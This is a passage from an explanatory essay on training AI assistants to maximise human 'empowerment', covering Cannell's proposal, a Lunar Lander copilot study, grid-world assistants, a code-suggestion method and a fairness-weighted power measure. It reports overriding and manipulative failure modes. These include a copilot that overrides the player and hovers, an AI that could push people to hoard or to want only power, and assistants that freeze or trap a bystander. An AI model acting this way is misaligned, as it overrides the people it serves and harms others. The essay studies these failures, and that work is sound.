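Cannell accepts that a far-sighted AI would favour saving over spending, but thinks this conflicts less with what people want than it seems to, because a lot of spending converts one kind of power into another. Spending money on an evening with friends strengthens those friendships, and an expensive trip in a submarine provides knowledge and a good story. Cannell admits that this doesn't apply to an expensive meal eaten alone at home. For pleasures like that, the AI could use a learned model of people's short-term wants, which Cannell thinks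 would be easier to get right than a model of their long-term values.

That is a reasonable compromise, but it brings back the original difficulty. To learn what people want in the short term, the AI would again have to work out from their choices whether a dinner is an end or a means.

People also close off options on purpose. One critic mentions protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Marriage, parenthood and promises are more common examples, and people make promises partly because they are hard to get out of. An AI that kept trying to restore your options would be working against what you chose.

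The hardest case that critics raised is someone who wants to die. Cannell replies that any successfully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because people who want to die usually want their suffering to end and would choose to live without it if they could. On this view, the case supports empowerment. The reply is good where the suffering can be relieved, but less convincing for a dying patient whose suffering nobody can relieve. Another participant pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. Cannell's reply also doesn't address the protesters, who aren't suffering from anything that an AI should cure.

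The AI might also change what people want. It has no interest in what you would use your power for, so it might persuade you to want only power. People who started out caring about different things could all end up wanting the same thing. Cannell answers that the AI would have no reason to change your long-term aims, since empowering you means making you better able to achieve them. A very capable AI could also make you richer more easily by doing the work itself than by brainwashing you into working harder.

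However, Cannell concedes that such an AI might want to make people more patient. This concedes a lot, because someone who could always be persuaded to save a little longer would be a miser, whatever they were saving for.

### A copilot that would not land

Researchers have tried out a version of this idea with real people. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained a copilot to help people play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see where the flags were. Its reward was

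total reward = task reward + c × the player's empowerment

where c sets how much empowerment counts. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers used a substitute. They simulated ten random flights from the lander's current position and measured how widely the endpoints varied.

Twenty people each played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the empowerment term. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the empowerment term and 17 percent without it. The copilot trained with the term had learned to slow and steady the lander, which made it easier to steer.

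These results used a c of 0.001, the value that had worked best in simulations. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can still go in many directions from the air but not from the ground. Hovering was the equivalent of staying at the means in the three-state world.

Cannell sees this as a matter of choosing the right settings, and argues that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the lander could run out of fuel and crash, and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would leave them with far more options than hovering, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would land.

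This is right about the lander, but it makes the hoarding problem worse, because the further ahead an AI looks, the more reason it has to discourage people from spending their money. As one critic noted, an AI with a short horizon may hover and one with a long horizon may never let you buy anything, and it isn't obvious what horizon in between would suit every decision.

The alternative is to infer what people want, which has its own failures. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where a simulated person was trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. In the hardest version, there were blocks on all four sides of the person:

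| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the assistant guessed wrong, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, so neither moved again. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and empowerment is better otherwise. They suggest combining the two methods.

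### Leaving the decisions to people

More recent work has applied empowerment to language models. One reason to try this is that developers often train assistants on users' approval, and people may approve of an answer that does them no good later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that conversations with them have real potential to disempower people. It warns that optimising assistants for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment.

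In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much. They begin with something useful, then guess wrongly what the programmer wants, and the programmer has to clean up.

Their method, called Empower, trains the assistant to write only what is predictable and then stop. It cuts off a program someone has already written at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch of the original text whose probability stays above a threshold. It therefore finishes a standard line that the programmer has started, but leaves the next line to the programmer if it could go several ways. The method doesn't need user ratings or guesses about users' goals.

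In simulated tests, a language model played the programmer and tried to solve competition problems. On average, its success rate was nearly three times as high with Empower as with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation (a 192 percent increase).

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One had the special training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to short suggestions.

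| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant. They may have preferred Empower largely because it interrupted them less. To test whether it also chose better places to stop, the researchers would need to compare it with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions. They did this only with simulated programmers, where cutting suggestions to about the same length didn't work as well. All the tests used competition problems, which differ a lot from everyday programming.

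This assistant can't hover or hoard because it only makes suggestions, which the programmer can ignore. Ellis and colleagues expect that later assistants could take predictable actions on a person's behalf. That would be riskier because people's most predictable actions include habits that no longer benefit them. For example, an assistant that accepted every extra shift on the nurse's behalf because she always had would again be treating her means as an end.

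### Empowering whom?

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) tested this in small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the user's way. They generated 400 layouts and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They checked whether the bystander had less influence over events than with an assistant that acted at random.

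Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander worse off in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 percent. The 96 percent figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did whenever the bystander moved near the user. Other assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no reason to go there.

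These assistants harmed the bystander as a side effect of an objective that left the bystander out. When Yang and colleagues instead trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where the earlier assistant had done harm, and had no significant gain or loss in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

A plain sum also treats an extra option for a powerful person as no less important than one for somebody who has hardly any. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that gives more weight to people with little power:

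total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is each person's power in bits, Σ adds up the terms for everyone, and ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the measure gives to people with less power. Suppose ξ is 1, and one person has 1 bit of power and another has 5. The measure is then 0.91. Giving the weaker person another bit raises it to 1.83, but giving that bit to the stronger person raises it only to 0.96.

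Heitzig and Potham also change how they measure each person's power. One of Cannell's critics had imagined an AI that sits a person in front of a machine that scrambles everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. By the usual formula for empowerment, this person would have enormous control because each action would lead to a different result, even though they couldn't use that control to get anything they wanted.

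Heitzig and Potham instead ask how likely the person would be to attain each of many possible goals, given what they know and how people actually behave. They square these probabilities and add them up, and the person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the total. Someone who is sure to attain any of four goals they might choose has 2 bits of power. With only an even chance of attaining whichever goal they chose, they would have 0 bits. The scrambling machine would add almost nothing to a person's power by this measure, because the person couldn't tell which action led to which result.

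Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They support this with an analysis of simplified situations and leave experiments to a companion paper. Their measure still counts what people could attain rather than what they go on to enjoy, so it doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to value it when someone spends their savings.
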